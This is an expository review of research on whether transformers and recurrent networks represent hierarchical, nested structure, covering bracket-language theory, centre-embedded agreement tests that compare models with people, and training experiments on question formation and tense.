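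A small change to the search would connect each closer to its own opener. The depth after "]" is 1, so its partner is the latest opener at depth 2, which is "[". Another head could connect each opener to the bracket around it by attending to the latest opener whose depth is one lower. These links form a tree, although each position stores only a bracket's type, whether it opens or closes, its position and its depth. Later symbols don't change the links or the stored values, so the mechanism is consistent with substring invariance.

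It also meets Klein's own standard for a format. He quotes a programming textbook's point that any procedures that reliably return the two parts of a pair implement a pair. By the same reasoning, a procedure that reliably returns the innermost open item implements the top of a stack. A stack is just a list with restricted access, as Klein could reply, but the links between each bracket and the one around it are still supralinear on his definition.

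Brackets are much easier to parse than English. The symbol "[" always opens a pair, but "that" opens a clause in "the dogs that the cat is watching" and not in "that cat". Nothing explicitly marks the end of the clause, either. A transformer would first have to identify which words open and close phrases, and Yao and colleagues' construction does not explain how.

Their training experiments show that transformers can learn nested brackets from examples. The networks trained on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, and were tested on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. Networks with two or more layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly if each position came with a single number that increased steadily through the string. With two standard ways of encoding position, they did well at the training lengths but not on longer strings.

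In further tests with up to 128 kinds of bracket and 15 levels, two-layer networks got more than 94 per cent of closing brackets right on longer strings. At the maximum, a stack can hold about 4 × 10³¹ different sequences of brackets, so the networks cannot have memorised a response to each. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had also found that trained networks attended to the correct earlier bracket, much as the hand-built mechanism does.

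### Limits at unlimited length

An earlier proof seems to contradict this. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) first considers hard attention, in which each head takes information from a single position. He proves that no such transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognise nested brackets of every length, even with only one kind of bracket. Such a transformer also cannot recognise PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

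To prove this, Hahn fixes some of the symbols in a string so that they capture the network's attention. The network's answer then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, and c doesn't grow with the length of the string. So in a long enough string, changing some of the remaining symbols doesn't affect the answer. But changing any one symbol changes whether the number of 1s is even, so the network must sometimes be wrong.

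The proof does not apply to AⁿBⁿ, the pattern in the tamarin experiment. A transformer with hard attention can recognise AⁿBⁿ by checking that the first half of the string contains no B and the second half contains no A. Success on AⁿBⁿ is therefore weak evidence that transformers or people represent nested structure.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. For these networks, Hahn's result limits confidence, not accuracy. Under his assumptions, changing one earlier symbol out of n changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If two long strings differ only in one such symbol, the network's predictions for them must therefore be nearly the same, even if one string requires ")" next and the other requires "]". The network could still slightly favour the right bracket each time. Hahn explains that proving a similar limit on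 accuracy would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation.

Even the limit on confidence depends on design details. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises PARITY perfectly, then used layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales vectors, to make it as confident as they liked.

Yao and colleagues avoid Hahn's limits by capping the depth of nesting and allowing numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. They prove that a hard-attention network needs this growth even for two levels of nesting. The requirement is modest, because a computer needs about that many digits just to give each position a different number.

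Hahn points out that his limits apply only as strings grow without end. For any maximum length, it is possible to construct a transformer that makes no mistakes. Sentences rarely contain more than three levels of centre-embedding, and people can't handle unlimited depth either.

### Shortcuts to automata

Klein's alternative account of what transformers do relies on *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022). A finite-state automaton reads one symbol at a time, so it takes 1,000 steps to read 1,000 symbols. Liu and colleagues asked how a transformer, which may have only a few dozen layers, could get the same result in so few steps.

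Their answer is to treat each symbol as an instruction for changing the automaton's state and combine the instructions before applying them. Suppose the automaton is a light switch and each symbol means either "toggle" or "do nothing". Two toggles cancel out, so a layer can replace them with "do nothing". With eight symbols, one layer can combine neighbouring symbols into four pairs, the next can combine the pairs into two groups of four, and a third can work out the effect of all eight. A thousand symbols take about ten layers. Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut and prove that every finite-state automaton has one whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

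Many automata break down into simple counters and memories that can be reset, and a transformer can simulate these with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. For others, such as one that tracks repeated rearrangements of five objects, a fixed number of layers is not enough unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Roughly, TC⁰ contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, while circuits for NC¹ can get deeper as the input gets longer. Most theorists expect the classes to differ.

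Klein suggests that language models emulate an automaton in this way and so need no structure beyond a list. But a finite-state automaton can track nesting up to a maximum depth, and a transformer could be emulating one that does. A shortcut produces an automaton's result faster, whatever structure the automaton's states represent.

Tracking the nesting is also more efficient. In Liu and colleagues' general construction, the length of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of states. An automaton for 128 kinds of bracket and 15 levels would need about 4 × 10³¹ states, so the vectors would be impractically long. Yao and colleagues' networks handled the same brackets with at most 50 numbers per token in each layer. This is a reason to expect training to favour nested representations, although it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

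The shortcuts involve a kind of hierarchy, because they combine pairs and then pairs of pairs, but the groups need not be phrases. In "The dogs that the cat is watching", the simplest version would first combine "The dogs", "that the" and "cat is", and only the first of these is a phrase. Finding tree-shaped computation inside a transformer would therefore not by itself show that it represents the structure of a sentence.

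### From brackets to grammars

Most grammars are harder to process than brackets because the words don't show where each phrase begins and ends. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), Jerad, Svete and colleagues prove that a transformer can recognise any context-free language with the addition of looping and padding. Looping runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Padding adds blank positions after the sentence as working space.

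When each grammatical string has only one possible tree, their method is easy to picture. Each possible phrase gets a blank position, which records whether, for example, words 4 to 5 form a noun phrase. The network combines shorter phrases into longer ones until it finds out whether the whole string is a sentence. The amount of padding depends on the kind of language:

| Context-free languages | Padding for N words | If N = 20 | Repetitions grow with |
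|---|---|---|---|
| All | N⁶ | 64,000,000 | log N |
| One tree per string | N³ | 8,000 | (log N)² |
| One tree per string, and at most one smaller phrase inside each phrase | N² | 400 | log N |

These numbers leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly the number of padding positions grows, not exactly how many are needed. The general method needs so much padding because it has to allow for many ways of dividing the same string. Jerad and colleagues say the method may be impractical.

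If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no looping cannot recognise every context-free language. However, Jerad and colleagues cite a proof that fixed-depth transformers can recognise nested brackets of any number of kinds, provided that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, these transformers cannot evaluate every formula such as "(true or false) and true". Formulas add a difficulty beyond nesting, because the transformer must calculate a value at each level and use it in the next calculation.

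### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can get around the limit of a fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so producing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the network. To process ( [ ] ), for example, it could list the brackets that are still open after each symbol: first "(", then "( [", then "(" again, then nothing. At each step it only has to update the previous list using one new symbol.

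Hahn cites a 2019 proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues that a hard-attention transformer that can produce unlimited intermediate steps can emulate any Turing machine, a general model of a computer. It can therefore also emulate any machine with a stack.

Training a network to write out its steps can also change the method it learns. Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts their networks learned often failed on inputs longer than those in training. When they trained networks to write out each state, with attention that favoured recent positions, the networks learned to work step by step instead.

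Current models often write out their reasoning before answering a difficult question, so limits on a single pass don't necessarily apply to their final answers. But a model normally continues "The dogs that the cat is watching" without writing an analysis of the sentence first. If it tracks the relative clause, it must do so in the residual stream.

### What a network can represent and what it learns

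In proofs like these, researchers choose a network's values themselves, and ordinary training may never find them. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to recognise several context-free languages. On brackets of two kinds, the best of five fixed-depth networks reached 83 per cent accuracy, although a perfect solution exists. On palindromes, which read the same in both directions, the best reached 68 per cent, although a perfect solution exists there too, at least for hard attention with unlimited precision. Looping and padding raised the best scores to only 87 and 72 per cent.

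Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, trained small transformers on recursive tasks such as adding one to a binary number and listing the items in a tree. They reconstructed the methods the networks had learned and found that these were shortcuts, which did not use recursion and failed on cases rare in training. Theorists already knew how to construct transformers that solve such tasks correctly up to a maximum length.

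In theory, an ordinary transformer can therefore represent nesting at any depth people use, contrary to the claim that it can only represent linearly ordered structures. The theory doesn't show whether a network trained on English text learns to do this or relies on a shortcut, such as making the verb agree with the first noun.

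## Nested sentences: models and people on comparable tests

A transformer trained on ordinary text might track nested clauses or might rely on shortcuts. The most direct tests use sentences in which two subjects come before either of their verbs. Researchers have given such sentences to both models and people, but disagree about which did better.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

```
The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...
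     │             └─────── inner ───────┘    │
     └──────────────── outer ─────────────────┘
```

The outer dependency connects "keys" to "are", and the inner one connects "man" to "holds". "Cabinet" has no verb of its own, so it is an attractor for the inner verb. To test the inner verb, researchers give a model the words up to "cabinet" and check whether "holds" gets a higher probability than "hold". To test the outer verb, they add "holds" to the input and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is".

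Each of the three nouns can be singular (S) or plural (P), which makes eight versions. The name of each version lists these letters in order, so the sentence above is PSS. In PSP, "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", only the inner subject is singular. Researchers also use a short version without the attractor, "The keys that the man holds are". There the inner subject is next to its verb, so a model that matches each verb to the nearest noun gets the inner verb right.

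### A recurrent network with one long-term record

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested a 1,300-unit recurrent network trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia to predict the next word.

To find out how it kept track of number, they switched off units and tested it on simpler sentences like "The boys next to the woman know". They did the same with 19 other networks trained on the same text. When the subject was plural and the attractor singular, switching off two units reduced accuracy to chance on average. Switching off more made the networks choose the singular verb most of the time.

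In the original network, the most important unit took a positive value after a plural subject and a negative value after a singular one, and kept that value past other nouns until the verb. Other units also recorded number, but each new noun overwrote their record. The network therefore had a long-term record of one subject's number and a short-term record of the latest noun's number.

This led to the prediction that, in nested sentences, "keys" would occupy the long-term record until "are", leaving "man" only in the short-term record, where "cabinets" would overwrite it. The network should then get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, even though the outer subject is further from its verb. It did so in the long sentences, and when the two subjects differed in number, it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. In the short sentences, it made fewer errors on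 the inner verb and scored above chance.

Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian-speaking students. The students read each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. They too missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. In the long sentences they scored above chance on the inner verb, but only just (p = 0.028). Adding an attractor did not significantly worsen their performance, whereas it had greatly worsened the network's.

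The researchers concluded that the network had no genuinely recursive procedure. They also suggested that it might differ from people only in degree. Perhaps the network can track one long dependency and people can track two, but neither can track three.

### Transformers fail on the same verb

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test with eight transformers. Four were versions of GPT-2, tested in English. The largest of these was nearly perfect on both verbs of the short sentences. But with three more words, such as "near the cabinets", all four fell below chance on the inner verb of PSP sentences, while staying above chance on the outer verb.

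Two RoBERTa models, which are trained to fill gaps using the words before and after them, fell below chance on both PSP and SPS sentences. The last two models were Italian and did badly even on the short sentences, probably because they had too little training. Their results are therefore weak evidence about nesting.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) had released the GPT-2 results a year earlier under a blunter title, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The comparison is between models tested in English and people tested in Italian, which marks verbs differently. The English plural form "hold" is also the infinitive and the form used after "I" and "you", so it is much more common than "holds". A model that favours common forms will do badly whenever the right answer is singular. The English models did make more errors on singular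 verbs, while the Italian recurrent networks tended to favour the singular.

### What a score below chance reveals

A model that guessed would choose the right verb half the time, so one that is nearly always wrong must be consistently using the wrong information. We can't identify that information from the PSP sentences alone, because several shortcuts all lead to the wrong verb: agreeing with the first noun, agreeing with the nearest noun, agreeing with the majority of the nouns, or always choosing the plural.

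The other seven versions help separate these shortcuts. Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) reports error rates on all eight for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. With no text before the test sentence, Chinchilla chose the wrong inner verb in 92 per cent of PSP sentences. It was also wrong in 25 per cent of SSS sentences, where all the nouns are singular, so neither the first nor the nearest could mislead it. Some of its errors must therefore come from a general preference for plural verbs.

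Averaging each version with its mirror image, such as PSP with SPS, should remove most of that preference and leave the effect of the other nouns. The table shows these averages for the inner verb, calculated from Lampinen's figures. The last column shows the Italian students' results from the first time after practice that they saw a mistake on the inner verb of each version.

| Nouns that differ in number from the inner subject | Chinchilla, no examples | Chinchilla, two examples | Chinchilla, eight examples | People, first encounter |
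|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 2% | 2% | 13% |
| Only the nearest noun | 40% | 4% | 4% | 26% |
| Only the outer subject | 20% | 3% | 3% | 51% |
| Both | 53% | 16% | 10% | 40% |

Without examples, the nearest noun misled Chinchilla more than the outer subject did. But Chinchilla was wrong 40 per cent of the time in the second row, where a model that always agreed with the nearest noun would be wrong every time. It seems to have had some information about the inner subject, but it also tended to agree with the nearest noun and to favour the plural.

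The students made a different kind of mistake. The outer subject misled them about twice as often as the nearest noun did, as if they had kept track of both subjects but mixed the two up. The figures for people come from about 55 students per version, so differences of a few points mean little, but this difference is large.

### Giving the models some practice

Lampinen mainly argued that the earlier comparison had not treated models and people alike. The students read instructions, did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and received feedback after each of 540 sentences. The models received only the beginning of one sentence. They had also learned from web text full of jokes, hurried comments and grammatical mistakes, and nothing in the test indicated that this sentence should be grammatical.

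He therefore put a few correct sentences before each test sentence. One of the shorter prompts was "The computer that the children build is fancy" followed by "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". The examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences, and none came from the hardest versions. Chinchilla's error rate on PSP sentences fell from 92 per cent to 19 per cent with two examples and to 16 per cent with eight. With two examples, both Chinchilla and a model a tenth of its size did better than the students in all eight versions. The smaller model made errors on 25 per cent of PSP sentences.

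Lampinen then tested harder sentences, some of which began with an extra plural phrase, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts". This phrase adds one more level of embedding. On the hardest sentences of this kind, Chinchilla got "interrupts" wrong 39 per cent of the time. That was still better than the students had done with one level fewer, though nobody tested people on the deeper sentences.

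When Lampinen added two more plural phrases just before the verb, instead of another level, the errors rose only to about 20 per cent. He takes this contrast as a sign that the model gives more weight to nouns higher in the tree than to those near the verb. That may be right, but the nearest noun was already plural before he added the phrases, so a nearest-noun rule would also predict little change. Chinchilla's low error rate is better evidence against that rule.

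Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. A search of Chinchilla's web training text found none of the test sentences. It found 181 strings with a similar pattern, and Lampinen read 50 of them. All 50 had a singular first noun, and 40 began with "The fact that the". The model had therefore seen very few, if any, sentences with a plural outer subject in this construction.

Lampinen also reanalysed the students' data. The first time students saw an error on the inner verb after practice, they missed it 54 per cent of the time in PSP sentences and 62 per cent of the time in PSS sentences. He concludes that people may at first do no better than chance on the hardest sentences. The students seemed to improve on PSP sentences with repetition, but each saw that kind of error only five times and the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

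However, "chance" is hard to define for the students. An error here is a missed mistake, so the error rate also depends on how readily a student calls sentences incorrect. Someone who called every sentence incorrect would make no errors. Up to two-thirds of the sentences contained some kind of mistake, which gave the students a reason to expect one. The claims that people began at chance and that they were above chance overall are therefore both uncertain. But people clearly found these sentences very difficult, even with far more practice than the models had.

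### Did the examples teach the task?

A sceptic could say that the examples gave Chinchilla an ability it had lacked. Some of Lampinen's own results support this. Without examples, telling the model that it was taking part in a language comprehension study and should use correct grammar hardly helped. Telling it that the sentences were grammatical and chosen by Noam Chomsky helped more, but it still scored below chance on PSP sentences, whereas people would normally understand such instructions.

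The model also picked up incidental patterns from the examples. One of Lampinen's shuffled prompts happened to contain mostly sentences with a singular outer subject and a plural inner one, and with this prompt Chinchilla did worse on sentences with the opposite arrangement. Chinchilla also got the outer verb wrong in 4 per cent of PSP sentences without examples, but in 21 per cent with eight examples. Examples can therefore shift a model's preference for singular or plural verbs as well as prompt it to be grammatical.

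But the two-sentence prompts could hardly have taught the model how to find the inner subject. In "The chairs that the professor buys", the inner subject is right next to its verb, so a learner that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the prompt sentences right and still fail whenever the nearest noun differed in number from the inner subject. Instead, Chinchilla's errors on sentences where only the nearest noun differed in number fell from 40 to 4 per cent. Even a prompt with no nested clauses, made of sentences like "The singers know that the violinist plays", reduced its PSP errors to well below the students' rate.

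The most plausible explanation is that training had already given Chinchilla a way to find the inner subject, and the examples made the model use it more. If so, the model scored low without examples because it uses that ability unreliably when no text comes before the sentence. In ordinary use, a sentence usually follows other text, which may help in the same way as the examples.

### Three and four levels of embedding

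Models can also answer questions about who did what. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025), Hardt tested GPT-4 on sentences with up to four levels of centre-embedding. A typical level-two sentence is "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". "Who saw who?" is about the innermost verb, and the answer is that the driver saw the student. "Who hit who?" is about the next verb out, and the student hit the teacher.

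| Question | Solved examples in the prompt | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost verb | 0 | 50.0% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost verb | 5 | 100% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Next verb out | 0 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next verb out | 5 | 90.5% | 98.0% | 41.0% |
| Next verb out | 25 | 99.5% | 100% | 84.0% |

Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 usually identified the subject of the innermost verb but not its object. Hardt checked 30 of its wrong answers about that verb, and 28 had the right subject but the wrong object. The subject is easier to identify because it comes immediately before the verb.

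In an informal survey, nine people answered 61 per cent of similar questions correctly at level two and 53 per cent at level three. They scored higher than GPT-4 given no examples and much lower than GPT-4 given five, but nine people are too few for a firm comparison.

Hardt suggests that GPT-4 may have learned the grammar of unlimited nesting that Chomsky attributes to people, and may have fewer limits on using it than they do. On this view, a language model could reveal that grammar more clearly than people can, just as motion in a vacuum chamber reveals Newton's laws more clearly because there is less friction. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive", partly because GPT-4 still does worse at level four.

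Another reason for caution is that a question about the innermost verb can be answered without tracking the nesting, since the answer is in the last two nouns before the first verb. Hardt therefore added the question about the next verb out. In a further test, he added adjectives to some of the nouns so that counting words would not work, and GPT-4 still reached 95 per cent at level two and 100 per cent at level three with 15 examples.

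But a model could get the answers by counting nouns. The examples always had the same depth as the test sentence. If they also asked about the same verb, the answer at level three would always be the third noun followed by the second. Mixing depths and questions within a prompt would remove this shortcut. Until someone does that, the results are good evidence that GPT-4 can extract the right nouns from very confusing sentences, but weaker evidence that it does so by tracking how the clauses nest.

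### Seven difficult structures

In a larger comparison, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (October 2025), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Each person did two practice items, then read one sentence and answered one question about it, so nobody could improve with repetition. People answered an average of 28.3 per cent of the questions correctly.

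Four of the seven structures behind that average were garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misinterpret at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to take "the deer" as the thing hunted. Only 13 per cent of people gave the expected answer, no, when asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" But only 19 per cent gave it after the unambiguous version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Most people probably made the sensible inference that a man hunting near a deer is hunting that deer, which has little to do with sentence structure.

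The results for double centre-embedding are more relevant. After "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", people answered "Who did the student like?" correctly 32 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both scored 98 per cent, and the open-weight Llama-90B scored 88 per cent. The models first saw a few solved examples, some with a single relative clause but none with double embedding. GPT-5 did equally well at low and high reasoning effort.

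This does not mean that GPT-5 knows more grammar than people do. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds and could not look back, whereas a transformer can use every earlier word when it answers. People also had only five seconds to respond. Amouyal and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, and they suspect that the models' advantage comes from more working memory. Their question is also about the innermost clause, so a reader who remembered only "the teacher that the student liked" could answer it.

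Each nested sentence had a simpler counterpart, in this case "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". Qwen-8B, a fairly small model, scored 90 per cent on the simpler sentences and 66 on the nested ones, so nesting made the task harder for it, as it does for people. GPT-5 scored 95 per cent on the simpler sentences and 98 on the nested ones. Nesting no longer seems to cause the strongest models any difficulty, so they resemble people less on this structure than some weaker models do.

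At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 got 47 per cent of garden-path sentences right, compared with 94 per cent of sentences with the other three structures. More reasoning improved its garden-path scores by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the type.

### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Hardt did this with a set of sentences, half of them complete and half missing a verb, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People often accept the incomplete kind, such as "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy". GPT-4 scored between 41 and 53 per cent when given either no examples or five. With ten examples, it scored 84 per cent at nesting level two, 67 at level three and 59 at level four.

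The same model had answered every level-two question about the innermost verb correctly when given only five examples, so its grammaticality judgments were a poor measure of how well it could process sentences.

Hardt describes two earlier studies that disagree partly about this difference. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked models from the GPT-3 family for judgements and found them at chance on grammatical centre-embedded sentences. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. The models had little or no trouble with most constructions. Centre-embedding was the exception, but people were also near chance on it.

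A model asked whether a sentence is grammatical has to work out what standard the questioner means by "grammatical" and apply it to the sentence. Someone who speaks English perfectly may be unable to do this for an unusual sentence, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model does not use structure when it produces text. A correct answer, or a fluent explanation of one, isn't strong evidence that it does, because the model could be reproducing discussions of grammar from its training text.

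### Deleting words without mentioning grammar

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, tested whether people and ChatGPT use phrases without asking about phrases directly. They told both that a man called John has a special way of speaking, and that he would say "She had" for "She had an idea". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not.

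A single example fits many rules, including some about word positions, but both people and ChatGPT deleted whole constituents more often than chance. In one set of sentences with matching structures in the two languages, people deleted a constituent 93 per cent of the time in English and 97 per cent in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87 per cent of the time in English but only 43 per cent in Chinese, which was still above chance. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results on a more varied set of constituents.

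As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the deletion task alone, giving it information about each word and its position. It was close to chance after one example and, in the first experiment, needed about 50 to match people and ChatGPT. This shows that one example does not contain enough information to solve the task, so people and ChatGPT must have used prior knowledge. But the baseline had not learned to predict ordinary text, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's knowledge concerned phrases or simpler statistics, such as which words tend to begin and end phrases. An n-gram model trained on the same text as ChatGPT would be a better comparison.

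The choice between two constituents is more informative. Suppose the example deletes a noun phrase that is directly inside a verb phrase, and the new sentence has a verb phrase containing "for the future". Someone could delete "the future", because it is also a noun phrase, or "for the future", because it has the same place in the tree. In English, both people and ChatGPT tended to delete the whole phrase "for the future". In Chinese, both tended to delete only the noun phrase. Native Chinese speakers who did the task in English followed the English pattern. Simple rules such as "delete everything after the verb" would explain some of the English answers, but not why the preference changes with the language.

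Researchers can reconstruct a tree for a sentence by repeating the task with many different examples, because each example encourages a different deletion. If a participant given "The dogs chased a cat" deletes "a cat" after one example and "chased a cat" after another, the first phrase fits inside the second, as a noun phrase fits inside a verb phrase. If the participant also deleted "dogs chased", that string would overlap with "chased a cat" without either containing the other, and no single tree could include both. Liu and colleagues report reconstructing trees this way for both people and models.

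Agreement tests do not provide this kind of evidence, because a model can choose the right verb by finding the right noun, without treating "the man near the cabinet" as a unit. Deleting such a phrase as a whole comes closer to treating it as what linguists call a constituent. The task is artificial, though, and a model that uses phrases to solve a puzzle might not use them to predict the next word.

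### No shared test for models, people and monkeys

No published study seems to give transformers, people and monkeys the same sequence task. The bracket task compares people with monkeys and crows, and the agreement task compares people with models. The two sets of results can't be combined because people's scores don't mean the same thing in both tasks. US adults nested the brackets on 93 per cent of trials, but in the hardest sentences the Italian students missed about half the errors on the inner verb the first time they met such errors.

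We therefore can't rank the three kinds of learner, or say whether a transformer handles sequences more like a person or more like a monkey. We also don't know how a transformer's mistakes would compare with people's or monkeys'. After learning { } and { [ ] }, a model might nest the two inner pairs, cross them, or finish one pair before starting the other, as the monkey Coltrane did.

A fair version of the test would need invented symbols, because language models have seen huge numbers of nested brackets in computer code. It would also need two kinds of model. A large language model prompted with a few solved lists would be the closer comparison with an adult, because it could apply what it had learned from text. A small transformer trained from scratch on the lists alone would be closer to the monkeys, which had no language to draw on. If researchers recorded every response, they could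 estimate how often each learner used a nested order, used a crossed order or relied on which symbols it had learned to expect next to each other, as Ferrigno and colleagues did for people and monkeys.

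## Training experiments: which rule do models learn when the data fit both?

A large language model's training text contains almost every kind of sentence, so its success on nested sentences doesn't show whether it would have learned a hierarchical rule or a surface one from text that fit both. To find out, researchers train small networks from scratch on sentences they generate themselves, leaving out any that fit only one of the rules. A learner's tendency to favor one rule over another when its training data fit both is called its inductive bias.

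### Turning statements into questions

Most of these experiments use yes-or-no questions, which a learner can form by moving either the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). The two rules give the same question for "The dog can bark" and for "The dog will chase the cat that can climb". They differ on "The dog that can bark will run", where the linear rule gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" Researchers train a network on questions formed from sentences like the first two and test it on sentences like the third.

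About half the training examples only require the network to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a relative clause inside the subject, such as "The dog that can bark will run". Without them, the network could fail on the test sentences simply because it had never been trained on that structure. Networks often drop or confuse words later in a question, so researchers usually score just the first word, which is enough to identify the auxiliary the network moved.

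The design imitates the situation Noam Chomsky thought children face, in which they rarely or never hear questions of the third kind but learn the hierarchical rule anyway. He concluded that people are born with a preference for rules based on structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Some linguists dispute that such questions are so rare. Experiments on networks can test whether a learner with no built-in trees ever learns the hierarchical rule, though they can't settle what children hear.

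### Recurrent networks and built-in trees

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 recurrent networks of six designs on a miniature English with 66 words. Only one design, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, had a strong bias toward fronting the main auxiliary. A GRU learns how much of its earlier record to keep. Networks of the same design often behaved differently when they started from different random values. All six designs were more likely to front the main auxiliary when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects, like "does" and "do", than when they never changed form, like "can" and "will". Agreement depends on sentence structure, so it gave the networks an extra clue.

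Most of the networks that wrongly moved the first auxiliary to the front still encoded which auxiliary was the main one. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on these networks' internal vectors, the classifiers could usually pick out the main auxiliary.

A preference for the main auxiliary might also have come from a quirk of the question task. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) therefore added a second task, in which networks put past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra". A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will produce "swim". Both rules gave the same answer in the training examples. The table shows how often some of the networks followed the hierarchical rule on the generalisation set.

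| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU without attention, with brackets around phrases in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based network with trees that always branch to the right | 5% | 7% |

The GRU that did well on questions failed completely on tense, so it had no general preference for hierarchy. Only the network whose computations followed the correct tree did well on both tasks. Marking the phrases with brackets was not enough, and neither was using a tree of the wrong shape. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require built-in structure, at least for a learner that has only text. But their successful network was given the correct tree for both the statement and the answer, which is a lot of help.

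The study also trained ordinary GRUs and tree-based networks on examples that fit only one of the two rules. Both learned to front whichever auxiliary that rule required, with 100 per cent accuracy. Their choices on ambiguous data therefore came from a bias that unambiguous data could override.

### Pretraining on ordinary text

Small transformers at first looked no better than recurrent networks. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) compared some trained from scratch with T5 and BART, transformers that had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text. All of them learned the same ambiguous tasks. In English questions with a relative clause in the subject, the transformer trained from scratch moved the main auxiliary to the front 7 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for T5 and 96 per cent for BART.

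Another task was to make sentences passive. "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" should become "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". A network that has learned to move the second noun phrase to the front produces "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". The transformer trained from scratch moved the correct noun 4 per cent of the time, while T5 and BART always did. The researchers used such odd sentences because T5 and BART were unlikely to have seen the words together before.

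Pretraining gave these models a preference for hierarchical rules, even though nobody had marked any phrases in the text. But ordinary text, unlike the training examples, contains evidence for the hierarchical rule, including many sentences in which a noun comes between a subject and its verb, and probably some questions of the withheld kind. The result shows that transformers can learn about structure from text and apply it to a new task, but not that they would prefer hierarchical rules without such evidence.

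### Longer training, and a prediction for every word

Researchers usually stop training a network when it no longer improves on new sentences of the same kinds as its training data. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) continued training past that point. On average, their best design fronted the main auxiliary less than 40 per cent of the time at the usual stopping point and nearly 90 per cent by the end of training. Its performance on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped changing long before. In the tense task, accuracy rose from less than 50 to nearly 80 per cent.

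They call this structural grokking, after "grokking", a term for when a network generalises long after mastering its training examples. They trained networks with between two and ten layers, and those of intermediate depth generalised best, while the shallowest and deepest rarely succeeded. Murty and colleagues suggest that earlier transformers failed partly because they had too few or too many layers and partly because researchers stopped training them too soon.

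The two studies also differed in their training objective, which Murty and colleagues had not singled out. Mueller and colleagues trained their networks to predict the words of the answer from a statement, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word, including those of the statement, as ordinary language models do. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only predicting every word consistently led to hierarchical rules.

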